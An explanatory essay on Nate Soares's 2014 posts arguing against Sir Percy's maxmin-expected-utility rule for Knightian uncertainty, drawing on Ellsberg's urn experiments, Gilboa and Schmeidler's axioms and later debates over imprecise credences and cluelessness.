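# Nate Soares's 2014 posts on Knightian uncertainty and Bayesian agents

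## The conversation, the four posts and the worst-case rule

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that, according to those who use the term, nobody can express as a single probability. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk, while the founder of a firm with no precedent faces uncertainty. Knight wanted the distinction for a theory of profit because, as Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* explains, the two have quite different effects on what a business earns. Many decision theorists now call the unmeasurable kind ambiguity.

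The standard theory of rational choice has no separate place for Knightian uncertainty. In this theory, a Bayesian agent has a single credence for every claim, which is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. The agent updates its credences on new evidence by Bayes' rule. It also has utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent may be very unsure about a claim, but it still has a single numerical credence for it.

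*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), by Daniel Ellsberg, summarizes Knight's view that numerical probabilities do not apply when the decision-maker has no relevant statistics, cannot calculate the odds in advance, faces a unique event, or must make an important decision once and for all. But people bet on such events anyway. Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1926 to infer the strength of people's beliefs from their bets, so that a credence of 1/3 is the kind of belief that leads to a bet at 2 to 1. Leonard Savage later drew up axioms for choice, and anyone who obeys them acts as if they had a probability for every event. Ellsberg observed that if people's bets follow such axioms, an onlooker can measure a good deal of Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty, perhaps all of it. Knight himself had conceded that a man who knows an urn holds red and black balls, but has no idea how many of each,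 would in practice have to bet as though the chances were equal.

### Soares and Sir Percy

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI), gave much the same answer to a friend at a Stanford workshop on logic, rationality and intelligent interaction. Soares retells the conversation in stylised form and calls the friend Sir Percy. Sir Percy found it repugnant to put a probability on the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer simulation. Soares replied that one may feel uncomfortable with any particular number, but one eventually has to act, and acting means weighing the odds. Sir Percy agreed that this follows for anyone who maximises expected utility, but said that he maximised the *minimum* expected utility, given his Knightian uncertainty.

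Soares had not considered that a reasonable person might reject the goal itself, and he found his own objections vague next to Sir Percy's arguments. He developed his objections in four posts in 2014 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. The site's users had already argued about Knightian uncertainty in 2013, over an essay on free will by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, but Soares says the posts grew out of the Stanford conversation and does not mention Aaronson.

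In the first post, which provides the motivation, Soares makes the best case for Sir Percy and asks whether there are rational preferences that no Bayesian agent could have. In the second, he asks whether the Bayesian framework already has room for unforeseen events and for credences that nobody can state precisely. In the third, *Knightian uncertainty: Bayesian agents and the MMEU rule*, he asks whether an agent that maximises expected utility could still behave as Sir Percy does. In the fourth, *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, he argues that nobody should want to behave that way.

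### The coin toss

Sir Percy's own example was a coin that someone has already tossed. It may be weighted, and all one knows is that one's credence in heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. (A range like this, held in place of a single credence, is a credence interval.) Two bets are on offer for 50¢ each. The heads bet pays $1.10 if the coin came up heads, and the tails bet pays $1.10 if it came up tails. Suppose, for simplicity, that utility is proportional to money over such small sums.

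If p is the probability of heads, the heads bet is worth 110p − 50 cents on average, and the tails bet is worth 110(1 − p) − 50 = 60 − 110p cents.

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | −6¢ | +5¢ | +16¢ | −6¢ |
| Tails bet | +16¢ | +5¢ | −6¢ | −6¢ |
| Both bets | +10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |
| Neither bet | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |

A Bayesian agent will always want at least one of the bets. Whatever its credence p in heads, the expected values of the two bets add up to 10¢, so the better one is worth at least 5¢. The heads bet is favourable whenever p is above 5/11 (about 0.455), and the tails bet whenever p is below 6/11 (about 0.545), so every p from 0 to 1 falls in at least one of these ranges.

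Yet Sir Percy rejects both. When someone offers him the heads bet, he notices that the probability of heads may be only 0.4, in which case he loses 6¢ on average. When someone offers him the tails bet, he notices that the probability of heads may be 0.6, and again he stands to lose 6¢. If he can have the two together he gladly accepts, since he pays $1.00 and is certain to receive $1.10. The rule behind these choices is the MMEU rule, short for "maximise minimum expected utility". Write A for the set of available actions, P for the set of probabilities one considers admissible, and E_p[u(a)] for the expected utility of action a when the probabilities are p. The rule is then to choose the action that attains

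max_{a ∈ A} min_{p ∈ P} E_p[u(a)].

The agent finds each action's lowest expected utility across the members of the set P, then takes the action for which this figure is highest. Hill (2018), in the survey *Decision under Uncertainty*, treats the Bayesian agent as the special case in which P has only one member.

Sir Percy is pessimistic only about p, and only within his interval. For any given p, he averages over heads and tails in the ordinary way. Someone who considered only worst outcomes would turn down the heads bet even at a probability of 0.99, because it could still lose 50¢. Sir Percy's choice depends on how wide his interval is. If it runs from 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w, the lowest expected value of either bet is 5 − 110w cents, which is positive as long as w is below 1/22, or about 0.045. With an interval of 0.46 to 0.54, he would have taken either bet alone.

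He treats the pair differently because the two bets have different worst cases. The heads bet does worst at p = 0.4 and the tails bet at p = 0.6. He counts both worst cases when he values the bets separately, but he can't when he values them together, because the coin can't have both probabilities at once.

Soares objected at the time that a Bayesian would end up richer. Sir Percy answered that this is true only if someone can withdraw one of the bets, since otherwise he takes both and gains 10¢. He added that he does better in the worst case. Soares replied that every choice in life is a sort of bet on which action is best, and that offers in life expire all the time. That seems right, and it weakens Sir Percy's defence that he can take both bets. But it does not show that he is inconsistent, and Soares himself called these first complaints weak.

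### The urn and the tennis matches

The best evidence that many people share Sir Percy's taste comes from a thought experiment by Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Lowest chance of winning |
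|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. A Bayesian agent who prefers I to II must think red more probable than black. To prefer IV to III, the agent must think "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow", and since both include yellow, it must think black more probable than red. The size of the prize and the shape of the utility function don't matter, as long as the agent prefers the prize to nothing. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in an event where both pay the same. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with $100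 added on yellow, so an agent who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

The MMEU rule would produce this pattern. The probability of red is 1/3, and the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I and 0 for bet II, and it is 2/3 for bet IV and 1/3 for bet III, so the rule favors bets I and IV. A rule based on worst payoffs would not produce the pattern. Ellsberg noted that all four bets have the same worst payoff and the same best payoff, so a person who compared only those payoffs would be indifferent between the bets.

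Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the quality of their information as well as how probable things seem. He called what they dislike "ambiguity", which depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. Preferring bets with known odds to those with unknown odds is now called ambiguity aversion.

Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, by putting hypothetical questions to people, and they varied. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson were among those who kept to the axioms or said that they would. But a number of thoughtful people stood by their choices even after considering the conflict with the axioms, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him. According to Hill, later experiments have confirmed the general tendency to prefer known odds, though this leaves open whether the preference is wise. Howard Raiffa, another decision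 theorist, concluded instead from the answers Ellsberg gathered that people need more practice in following the axioms.

Soares changes the story by using a fresh urn, filled in the same way, for the second choice. A Bayesian agent with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones is indifferent both times. But the change matters, because with two urns, suspicion can also produce the usual answers, bets I and IV. If you think the person offering the bets has left the black balls out of the first urn and the yellow balls out of the second, you should choose those bets, and a Bayesian agent with the same suspicion will too. Suspicion can't explain those choices when both are made with a single urn of fixed contents.

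Two Swedish philosophers, Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), named the MMEU rule in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* and motivated it with three tennis matches. Soares calls these the balanced, mysterious and unbalanced matches. In the balanced match, you know a great deal about both players and expect a very close game. In the mysterious match, you know nothing about either player. In the unbalanced match, you know that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. Soares names these players Anabel and Zara and supposes that the better one would win 99 games out of 100.

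A Bayesian agent's credence that a given player will win is 0.5 in all three matches, so an even-money bet has the same value in each. Most people would rather bet on the balanced match, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought this preference could be rational. The matches differ in how well the evidence supports the figure of 0.5.

Their theory has two steps. A person begins with all the probability distributions that are compatible with what they know, which differ in reliability, meaning how well the person's information supports them. The person first discards every distribution that falls below a satisfactory level of reliability, which they set based partly on how much risk they are willing to run. Then they apply the worst-case rule to the distributions that remain.

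On a $1 bet at even money, the balanced match roughly breaks even, because the person keeps only probabilities at or very close to 0.5. For the unbalanced match, the person has to consider both 0.01 and 0.99, so the lowest expected value is a loss of 98¢. The mysterious match lies somewhere in between. If the person keeps everything from 0.2 to 0.8, say, the lowest expected value is a loss of 60¢. Those two limits are invented, and the example shows how much the result depends on the first step. The interval for Sir Percy's coin is given, but in most real cases somebody has to decide which probabilities are reliable enough to count.

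### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

So far the rule has the support of some examples and its intuitive appeal. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), two economists at Tel Aviv University, worked out exactly what a person commits to by following it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They consider a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns to each possible state of the world a lottery with known odds. In the 1989 article, they prove that these preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over C, for some utility function u and some closed, convex set C of probability distributions. A closed, convex set includes its boundary and any weighted average of its members, as the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 does. Adding a sixth axiom, which rules out a person who is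 indifferent between all acts, makes C unique.

The theorem shows that anyone who follows the rule satisfies the axioms, and that anyone who satisfies the axioms behaves as if they followed the rule with some particular set of probabilities, even if they have never thought about probabilities. One can therefore argue for or against the rule by arguing for or against the axioms.

Three of the axioms are also in the standard theory. Preferences are complete and transitive, they have no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom of independence. In the standard theory, if you mix two acts with the same third act in the same proportions, your preference between them should not change. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, giving the same lottery in every state.

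An example with an urn of black and white balls shows why they needed the weaker version. Suppose the probability of black may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and winning a bet has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. A bet on black and a bet on white each have a lowest expected utility of 0.3, so a follower of the rule is indifferent between them. Mixing the bet on white half and half with another bet on white leaves its value at 0.3. Mixing the bet on black half and half with a bet on white raises its value to 0.5, because the mixture gives a one-in-two chance of winning whichever colour is drawn. The follower now prefers the second mixture to the first, which violates full independence. Mixing with a constant act can't have this effect, because a constant act has the same utility whichever colour is drawn and so can't offset the risk of either bet.

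The remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, concerns the same kind of protection. If a person is indifferent between two acts, hedging with any mixture of them must be at least as good as either act alone. A Bayesian agent always satisfies the axiom, because it values the mixture exactly as much as either act. An ambiguity-averse person can strictly prefer the mixture. Sir Percy, for example, values each full-stake bet on his coin at −6¢, but half a stake on each gives him a sure 5¢.

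Hill points out that ambiguity aversion is not universal. If the balls could be any of ten colours, and people knew that one urn held equal numbers of each, they would tend to bet on the other urn, whose mix is unknown. If that preference is reasonable, reasonable people need not be averse to ambiguity.

The set C reflects a person's temperament as well as their beliefs, because the theorem recovers it from choices alone and choices depend on both. A set can therefore be wide because the person's evidence is poor or because they dislike uncertainty. Hill cites a further result that, among followers of the rule who share a utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when the first one's set contains the second one's. Two people with the same evidence about a coin could still bet from different intervals because one of them minds the uncertainty more. Nobody could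 tell from Sir Percy's bets alone how far his interval of 0.4 to 0.6 reflects what he knows about the coin and how far it reflects his dislike of not knowing.

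## Whether Bayesian probability already covers Knightian uncertainty

In his second post, Soares sets aside Sir Percy's dislike of uncertainty and asks what state of knowledge people are in when they say they have Knightian uncertainty. He answers that they are bounded reasoners, who cannot consider every hypothesis or compute their credences exactly, and that the label lumps together several of these limits. He discusses failures of prediction and introspection. He grants that the label may cover other things, but claims that a bounded reasoner can deal with all of them using ordinary probability.

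### Failures of prediction

A prediction can fail because the person never considered the hypothesis that turned out to be true. Very few people in the 1940s foresaw how common personal computers would become, and forecasts that left them out went badly wrong. Advocates of Knightian uncertainty often call such events black swans and cite them as a reason not to put probabilities on the future.

Soares attributes Knightian uncertainty to limited imagination. An ideal reasoner that considered every hypothesis a computer could express might start with poor probabilities but would never overlook a likely hypothesis. People do overlook likely hypotheses, even ones their evidence already supports, which is largely why black swans seem obvious afterwards. Soares recommends assigning high credence to "something I haven't thought of", valuing new information highly, and expecting one's credences to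 change.

Soares applies this to the claim that a cure for Alzheimer's disease will exist in 70 years, and supposes his credence is 50%. Most people would probably estimate this by imagining that medicine keeps advancing at its present rate. Soares also allows for developments that would astonish most people. He can't list the ones that would astonish him, but he can ask whether they would, on average, make a cure easier or harder to find, and raise or lower his credence accordingly. If he has no idea, he stays at 50% and expects his credence to change a lot.

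This is consistent. Suppose he expects his credence in 35 years to be either 10% or 90%, each equally likely. The average is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%, which is his credence today. Bayesian probability requires his present credence to equal the probability-weighted average of his possible later credences, but it doesn't limit how far apart those may be. If 90% were three times as likely as 10%, the average would be 70%, and that should be his credence today.

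Expecting a large change in his credence also affects what he should do. Suppose a bet on the cure costs 50¢ and pays $1.10, like Sir Percy's bets, and ignore the long wait for the money. The bet is worth 5¢ if he takes it now. If he can wait until his credence has moved, he will decline at 10% and accept at 90%, when the bet is worth 49¢. Waiting is therefore worth 24.5¢ on average. So a Bayesian agent can be just as reluctant to commit itself as people who claim Knightian uncertainty. But when the offer is about to expire, the Bayesian agent takes the bet for its 5¢, while someone who used the MMEU rule with an interval of 0.1 to 0.9 would refuse it.

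### Failures of introspection

People also lack precise credences because they can't find them by introspection. Their judgments shift with mood and the wording of the question. Soares thinks that even if a person's brain weighed evidence perfectly, the person would have access only to a vague feeling, or at best a range.

If asked the age of a Tyrannosaur skeleton, Soares would say it is probably between 66 and 67 million years. He would be uncomfortable naming the millennium in which the animal lived, and he would find it absurd to bet on the minute of its birth. A perfect Bayesian would be exactly 50% confident that the animal had been born by one particular minute. Soares then imagines a game in which the world's survival depends on his naming that minute. He would hate the game, but his best option would be to name the minute as accurately as he could.

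For such cases, he advises working out as many digits as possible, forming a rough distribution over the credences you ought to have, and taking its mean. If you suspect a bias, you correct for it unless you don't know its direction, in which case you have done your best. On this account, the uncertainty about the Tyrannosaur is measurable, and the only difficulty is that the situation requires more precision than the person can comfortably supply.

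The game shows that someone who has to name a number should try to name a good one. But most decisions don't require naming a number, and it takes a further argument to show that a person who picks one of two actions has thereby settled on a credence.

### What else could explain the preference

Soares had already warned in the first post that a Bayesian agent could show much of the behaviour that looks like ambiguity aversion. One cause is suspicion of whoever offers the bet. If a bookie offers you even money on Zara in the unbalanced tennis match, the bookie may know which player is better, so you should lower your credence that Zara will win. The same reasoning can make a Bayesian agent act like Sir Percy. An agent whose credence in heads is 0.5 will refuse the heads bet if the offer lowers that credence below 5/11, and it can refuse the tails bet for the same reason. It will still take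 the two bets together, since they guarantee a gain of 10¢.

Risk aversion is another cause. Most people would prefer a certain $1 billion to a 50% chance of $10 billion, because the first billion would improve their lives far more than the other nine. The odds in this example are known, so the preference comes from the utility of money. But risk aversion can't explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's single urn, which conflict with expected utility whatever the prize is worth to the person choosing.

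Soares also points to loss aversion. A bettor at the unbalanced match may learn within minutes that the bet is lost and then have to sit through the rest of the match. If this is more unpleasant than learning early of a win is pleasant, the bet has lower expected utility than the same bet on a close match. Soares considers loss aversion a known bias that people should try to reduce.

His last explanation is that a bet leaves out most of what a person expects. A Bayesian spectator expects a close contest at the balanced match and a rout at the unbalanced one. These forecasts look the same only when reduced to whether the first player wins. One commenter illustrated this with an idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a distribution over the probabilities one might come to hold. For the balanced match, the distribution has a narrow peak at 0.5, and for the unbalanced match it has a peak near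 each end. If Anabel wins one game at the unbalanced match, your credence that she wins the next should jump from 0.5 to 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.98. At the balanced match, it should barely change. The Bayesian agent's full set of credences includes this difference, even though the credence that Anabel wins a given game starts at 0.5 in both matches.

Soares accepts that people still avoid ambiguity once these other motives are set aside, and that a rational agent might conceivably do the same.

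### Bets from people who know more

The commenters wrote most about suspicion of the person offering a bet. One commenter on Soares's fourth post, *Knightian uncertainty*, described a person who flips a coin, looks at it and hides the result. Your credence in heads is 1/2, but you would be foolish to let this person choose which side of an even bet to take, because they would choose the winning side. The commenter proposed that a Bayesian who is offered a bet should either accept it or adopt a belief under which the bet is unprofitable.

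Another reader replied that this makes bets a poor test of beliefs. When someone says "if you think this coin is fair, bet me that it landed tails", you may decide that it probably landed heads and still think the coin is fair. A third complained that people can offer bets as a bluff, to look confident.

Soares had tried to handle such cases by separating "colloquial" bets from "Bayesian" ones. Con artists and other people who may know more than you offer colloquial bets, and a sensible person refuses most of them. A Bayesian bet arises whenever an agent has to choose what to do, and nobody can refuse it, because doing nothing is also a choice. The commenter with the hidden coin objected that con artists are part of nature, which also contains information you lack, and suggested a sharper distinction, that a bet is Bayesian if its outcome is independent of which side you are offered. Soares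 answered that he had meant the difference between feeling that an adversary is offering you a bet and feeling that you have to choose among all available actions. The commenter's definition is more useful because it identifies exactly when an offer should change your credence.

A commenter on the first post devised a case in which suspicion and ambiguity aversion lead to opposite choices. A casino has an urn like Ellsberg's, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. You flip a fair coin and then draw a ball, and you win $100 on black after heads or on yellow after tails. If b is the number of black balls, your chance of winning is ½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3, whatever the mix. The coin lands tails, and an employee who sees it offers to let you win on red instead of yellow.

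A follower of the MMEU rule should be delighted to switch from yellow to red, because red has a known chance of 1/3 and yellow may have no chance at all. But a suspicious person should wonder whether the employee offering the switch knows that the urn is full of yellow balls. So suspicion alone cannot explain what the rule recommends. The example doesn't show how much of people's actual ambiguity aversion is suspicion, since nobody reported offering real players the switch.

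### Aaronson and Yudkowsky on betting odds

The 2013 argument on LessWrong also depended on whether uncertainty must be reduced to betting odds. In the essay on free will that started it, Aaronson (2013) uses "freebit" for a quantum state left over from the early universe that nobody could learn enough about to assign it agreed probabilities. He suggests, though he is sceptical, that brains may amplify freebits into choices, which would make people unpredictable even statistically.

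Aaronson explains Knightian uncertainty by contrasting two events. Almost all reasonable people would give the same probability that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even in three weeks, but they would not agree on the probability that humans will make contact with aliens within 500 years.

In the discussion on LessWrong, the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, said that probabilities describe a state of mind. If he gives a 20% chance that 103,993 is prime, the uncertainty is a fact about him, not the number. He recognised Knightian uncertainty as the feeling he has when forecasting the arrival of advanced AI, because his estimates vary from one occasion to the next and he knows he is missing some of the causes. But he insisted that people must still turn this uncertainty into betting odds or violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are the conditions for a person's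 preferences to fit expected utility.

Aaronson disagreed. He said the standard arguments for probability assume that a rational agent will always take one side or the other of any bet. Without that assumption, an agent can have a range of probabilities. Another commenter replied that refusing a bet is just making a different bet. Aaronson thought this was true only in a limiting case of economic thinking, and pointed out that most people are averse to risk. That was a weak answer, because expected utility already allows for risk aversion. He could have answered that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern gambles with given odds, where a follower of the MMEU rule can obey them perfectly. Yudkowsky needed something like Savage's axioms, which also cover gambles with unknown odds, and which many of Ellsberg's subjects were willing to break.

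The two men were also partly answering different questions. Aaronson said that if forced at gunpoint to bet on a freebit, he too would use Bayesian methods, but that an equally rational person might reach a different probability. When a commenter asked why a superintelligent predictor should not treat all the possibilities as equally likely, Aaronson asked which possibilities it should count. If a person makes one choice on Earth A and another on an otherwise identical Earth B, the probabilities seem to be 1/2 each. If a third, slightly different Earth also counts, they become 1/3 and 2/3. This is consistent with Soares's position, since a Bayesian agent needs a credence of its own but doesn't need others to share it.

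Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, drew on Soares's posts in a 2023 essay about how people who assign credences to everything can argue productively with people who don't.

### Whether a choice reveals a credence

Anthony DiGiovanni attacked Soares's view more directly in January 2025, on a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He quotes Soares's remark that every decision is a sort of bet and replies that people can choose an action for other reasons, without having a view on which one has the better consequences. Someone who can't tell which of two projects will do more good over the whole future might pick the one that fulfils a duty to stop an ongoing atrocity.

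DiGiovanni's own example is a pause in AI development. A person considers many ways it could lower or raise the risk of human extinction, and still can't say which is more likely. This differs from a credence of exactly 50%, which any small piece of evidence would tip. Suppose an open letter for a pause grows from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures, and this is weak evidence in favour of pausing. DiGiovanni thinks the person may reasonably still have no view. In *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, he adds that a person may notice a precise number coming to mind and still prefer neither option.

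DiGiovanni also rejects Soares's advice to take the mean, because the answer can depend on how one describes the problem. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1. If every length is equally likely, the chance of a side below 1/2 is 1/2. If every face area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4, and if every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. DiGiovanni would rather keep a set of probability distributions than pick one arbitrarily, though he admits that the set's boundaries are somewhat arbitrary too.

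To choose an action given such a set, he begins with the maximality rule, under which action A is preferable to action B if and only if E_p[u(A)] > E_p[u(B)] for every p in the set P. An action is permissible if no available alternative is preferable to it. This rule is far more lenient than the MMEU rule. If Sir Percy can take only the heads bet, its expected value ranges from −6¢ to +16¢, so he may accept or refuse it. If he can take both bets, he is not permitted to refuse both, because taking both has a higher expected value than taking neither for every p in P.

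The leniency becomes a problem when the stakes lie in the distant future. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets may increase population growth, which would affect resources, wild animals, technology and even human survival. Some plausible probabilities favour one charity and some the other, so the maximality rule permits both. DiGiovanni accepts such results and calls our position cluelessness. Where he and Soares differ over a small bet, Soares's method at least produces an answer, while DiGiovanni's other reasons don't apply to a person who cares only about the money. But DiGiovanni is right that choosing the heads bet shows only that a person was willing to take it, not that their credence was above 5/11.

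### Precise credences in the 2026 debate

In August 2026, a competition for critiques of this argument drew 76 essays. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026) reports that the judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds. Several of the best entries accepted sets of probabilities but criticized the maximality rule. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) objects that a tiny change in the set's boundary can flip the rule's verdict. It suggests comparing the midpoints of the actions' ranges of expected value, which would shift only slightly. One judge doubted that this would help in practice, because nobody knows where the boundaries are.

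*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* (2026) relies on a mathematical result about actions that are not best under any of the admissible probabilities. Under standard assumptions, some mixed choice, in which a device with known odds picks the action, has a higher expected value than such an action under all of those probabilities. If those assumptions hold, even someone with a set of probabilities has grounds to rule some actions out. These actions are much harder to recognise in real life, and in the comments one participant gave up on the essay's practical test for identifying them.

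Others defended precise credences outright. A commenter on *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of his case, cited the philosopher Adam Elga, who argues that only precise credences satisfy the principle, roughly, that a rational person should not turn down both of two successive bets that together guarantee a gain. Sir Percy turns down both if he is offered his two bets one at a time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not made his case.

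Michael Dickens made the competition's best case for precise credences. He asks people to act as if they could give a probability for everything after enough thought, without requiring them to state one. His main argument is that DiGiovanni's worry proves too much, because we also can't list all the unknown ways a sandwich might kill us, yet we still eat sandwiches. Dickens sees a continuum from dice through geopolitics to the far future, with no obvious point at which to stop making best guesses. The most successful forecasters of world events give precise probabilities and do better than chance, even though they too face possibilities nobody has thought of.

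Dickens also defends the assumption that unknown considerations cancel out on average. Suppose Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks which is heavier. Dickens has faint reasons to guess each way and sees nothing wrong with expecting them to balance. If Alice then removes a pebble from the left pile, he leans towards thinking the left pile is still heavier, because an object picked at random is more likely to come from the bigger pile. A commenter objected that the pebble is informative evidence that outweighs the faint reasons. A fairer test would be a breeze that carries a little dust from one pile to the other. Using the dust to decide which pile is heavier requires already believing that the earlier reasons balanced exactly, which DiGiovanni denies.

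DiGiovanni replies to the sandwich example that the difference is one of degree. He thinks credences about ordinary matters are imprecise too, but that any reasonable way of making them precise favours eating lunch. On forecasting, he points out that nobody has a record of accurate predictions about the far future, and that success with two decimal places is no evidence for a third. Dickens's continuum is plausible, but the evidence for trusting a best guess gets weaker along it, from fairly strong for elections and wars a year or two away, to thinner for Soares's cure in 70 years, to almost none for the effects of bed nets on the whole future of humanity.

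## Two Bayesian agents that copy the rule, and Soares's case against it

Sir Percy said that he maximised his minimum expected utility, and Soares's first thought was that Sir Percy was using the word "utility" for the wrong thing. In his third post, Soares tries to support this by constructing Bayesian agents that choose exactly as Sir Percy does. No Bayesian agent can do this if it has one fixed credence in heads and its utility is proportional to money, so Soares imagines one agent with unusual beliefs, Paranoid Perry, and another with unusual values, Cautious Caul.

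Soares begins by arguing that it isn't a mistake in itself to refuse each of two bets on its own but accept them together. If a blue potion and a green potion each made you sick alone but together gave you superpowers, you would refuse either one by itself but pay for both, because you care about the outcome.

### Paranoid Perry

Perry believes that the coin has no definite weighting until Perry has chosen a bet, and that nature then picks whichever probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 is worst for Perry. That probability is 0.4 if Perry takes the heads bet and 0.6 if Perry takes the tails bet, so Perry expects to lose 6¢ on either bet alone. The two bets together bring in 10¢ whatever nature picks. Perry therefore refuses either bet alone and accepts the pair, as Sir Percy does.

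This works for any set P of admissible probabilities. Perry expects nature to respond to each action a with the member of P that makes E_p[u(a)] lowest. That lowest value is therefore Perry's expected utility for a, and an agent that maximises it follows the MMEU rule. With Ellsberg's urn, Perry expects the urn to contain no black balls if it bets on black, and no yellow balls if it bets on "red or yellow". It therefore chooses bets I and IV, as most people do.

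Economists read the rule similarly. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, describe it as a game against a "malevolent Nature" that responds to the decision-maker's choice. They also tested whether people in Ellsberg experiments think they are playing against somebody. Their urns held 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow, and 104 people made both of Ellsberg's choices, with €4 for each winning draw. Some knew that another participant had filled the urn and would earn whatever they won. Others knew that the person who filled it would lose whatever they won. A third group had the standard set-up, in which the experimenters fill the urn and don't explain how.

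When the urn-filler was friendly, 22.6% of people chose the known odds both times, compared with 48.5% when the urn-filler was hostile and 57.5% in the standard set-up. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so many people in ordinary Ellsberg experiments may be treating the experimenter as an opponent. That makes Perry's suspicion less outlandish than it sounds. But people were less wary when the urn-filler's interests matched their own, whereas Perry would be just as suspicious.

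The analysis by Dominiak and Duersch also implies that, with a single urn, Perry's choices depend on whether it considers the bets one at a time. Suppose Perry chooses for both draws at once, and the urn has 90 balls, b of them black. Bets I and IV win with chances 1/3 and 2/3, for a total of one expected win. Bets II and III win with chances b/90 and (90 − b)/90, which also add up to one, whatever b is. Nature therefore can't hurt Perry by changing b, and if Perry cares only about the expected number of wins, it is indifferent between the two pairs. Perry shows its usual preference for known odds when it treats each choice as a separate game, or when each choice has its own urn, as in Soares's version.

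### Cautious Caul

Caul believes that all the worlds its credence interval allows really exist, and that each contains a part of Caul. The coin has a 0.4 chance of heads in one world and 0.6 in another, and there is a world for every value in between. Caul cares only about the part that faces the worst odds, and Caul's actions determine which part that is.

If Caul takes the heads bet, its parts expect anything from a loss of 6¢ to a gain of 16¢, and Caul cares only about the part that expects to lose 6¢. If it takes the tails bet, it cares only about the part in the world where heads has a 0.6 chance, and that part also expects to lose 6¢. If it takes both bets, every part gains 10¢. So Caul too refuses each bet on its own but accepts the pair.

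Soares says Caul maximises its expected utility by maximising its minimum expected *dollars*. Caul looks like an exception to Bayesian theory only to someone who mistakes the dollars in each world for its utility. One commenter thought the difference between Perry and Caul was purely philosophical, since they would always make the same decisions.

### The bookie's offer

The two agents seem stranger in the unbalanced tennis match, where one player beats the other 99 times in 100 and nobody, except perhaps the bookie, knows which player is better. The bookie offers 2:1 odds on whichever player the agent chooses, so a $1 stake wins $2. The lowest admissible chance of winning is 0.01 for either player. The lowest expected value of the bet is 0.01 × $2 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.97, so both agents refuse it. A Bayesian agent with even credences expects to gain 50¢ from the same bet.

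| Odds on a $1 stake | Lowest expected value | Expected value at a credence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | −$0.97 | +$0.50 |
| 99:1 | $0 | +$49.00 |
| 100:1 | +$0.01 | +$49.50 |

At 100:1, Perry and Caul accept for an expected 1¢.

Soares has each agent explain its refusal to the bookie. Perry says that whichever player it picks will turn out to be the worse one, though it doesn't know how nature arranges this. Nature might be able to alter the past, or the bookie might have simulated Perry and be offering the bet only because Perry would pick wrongly. Caul says that if it backs either Anabel or Zara, it will care only about the world in which that player is the worse one.

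Ordinary suspicion doesn't justify these refusals, because this bookie lets the agent choose the player. To fear the offer, the agent has to think that somebody has predicted its choice or that its choice affects who is better. (The example also assumes that the agent names a player itself and can't make a mixed choice, which would change the odds.)

### Does this make the rule Bayesian?

Soares concludes that the Bayesian framework can accommodate Sir Percy's preferences. In a sense it can, but both ways of doing so have serious drawbacks. Perry's credence in heads is 0.4 if it bets on heads and 0.6 if it bets on tails, although the coin has already landed. Savage's theory doesn't allow this unless we describe the states of the world differently, because an agent in that theory has one set of probabilities for the states whatever it does.

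Caul's case is worse because its utility depends on which action it takes. If the theory allows this, almost any behaviour maximises expected utility, so calling an agent Bayesian rules out almost none. For example, an agent that accepts the heads bet on Mondays and refuses it on Tuesdays for no reason still maximises expected utility if its utility is 1 for whatever it does on each day and 0 for everything else.

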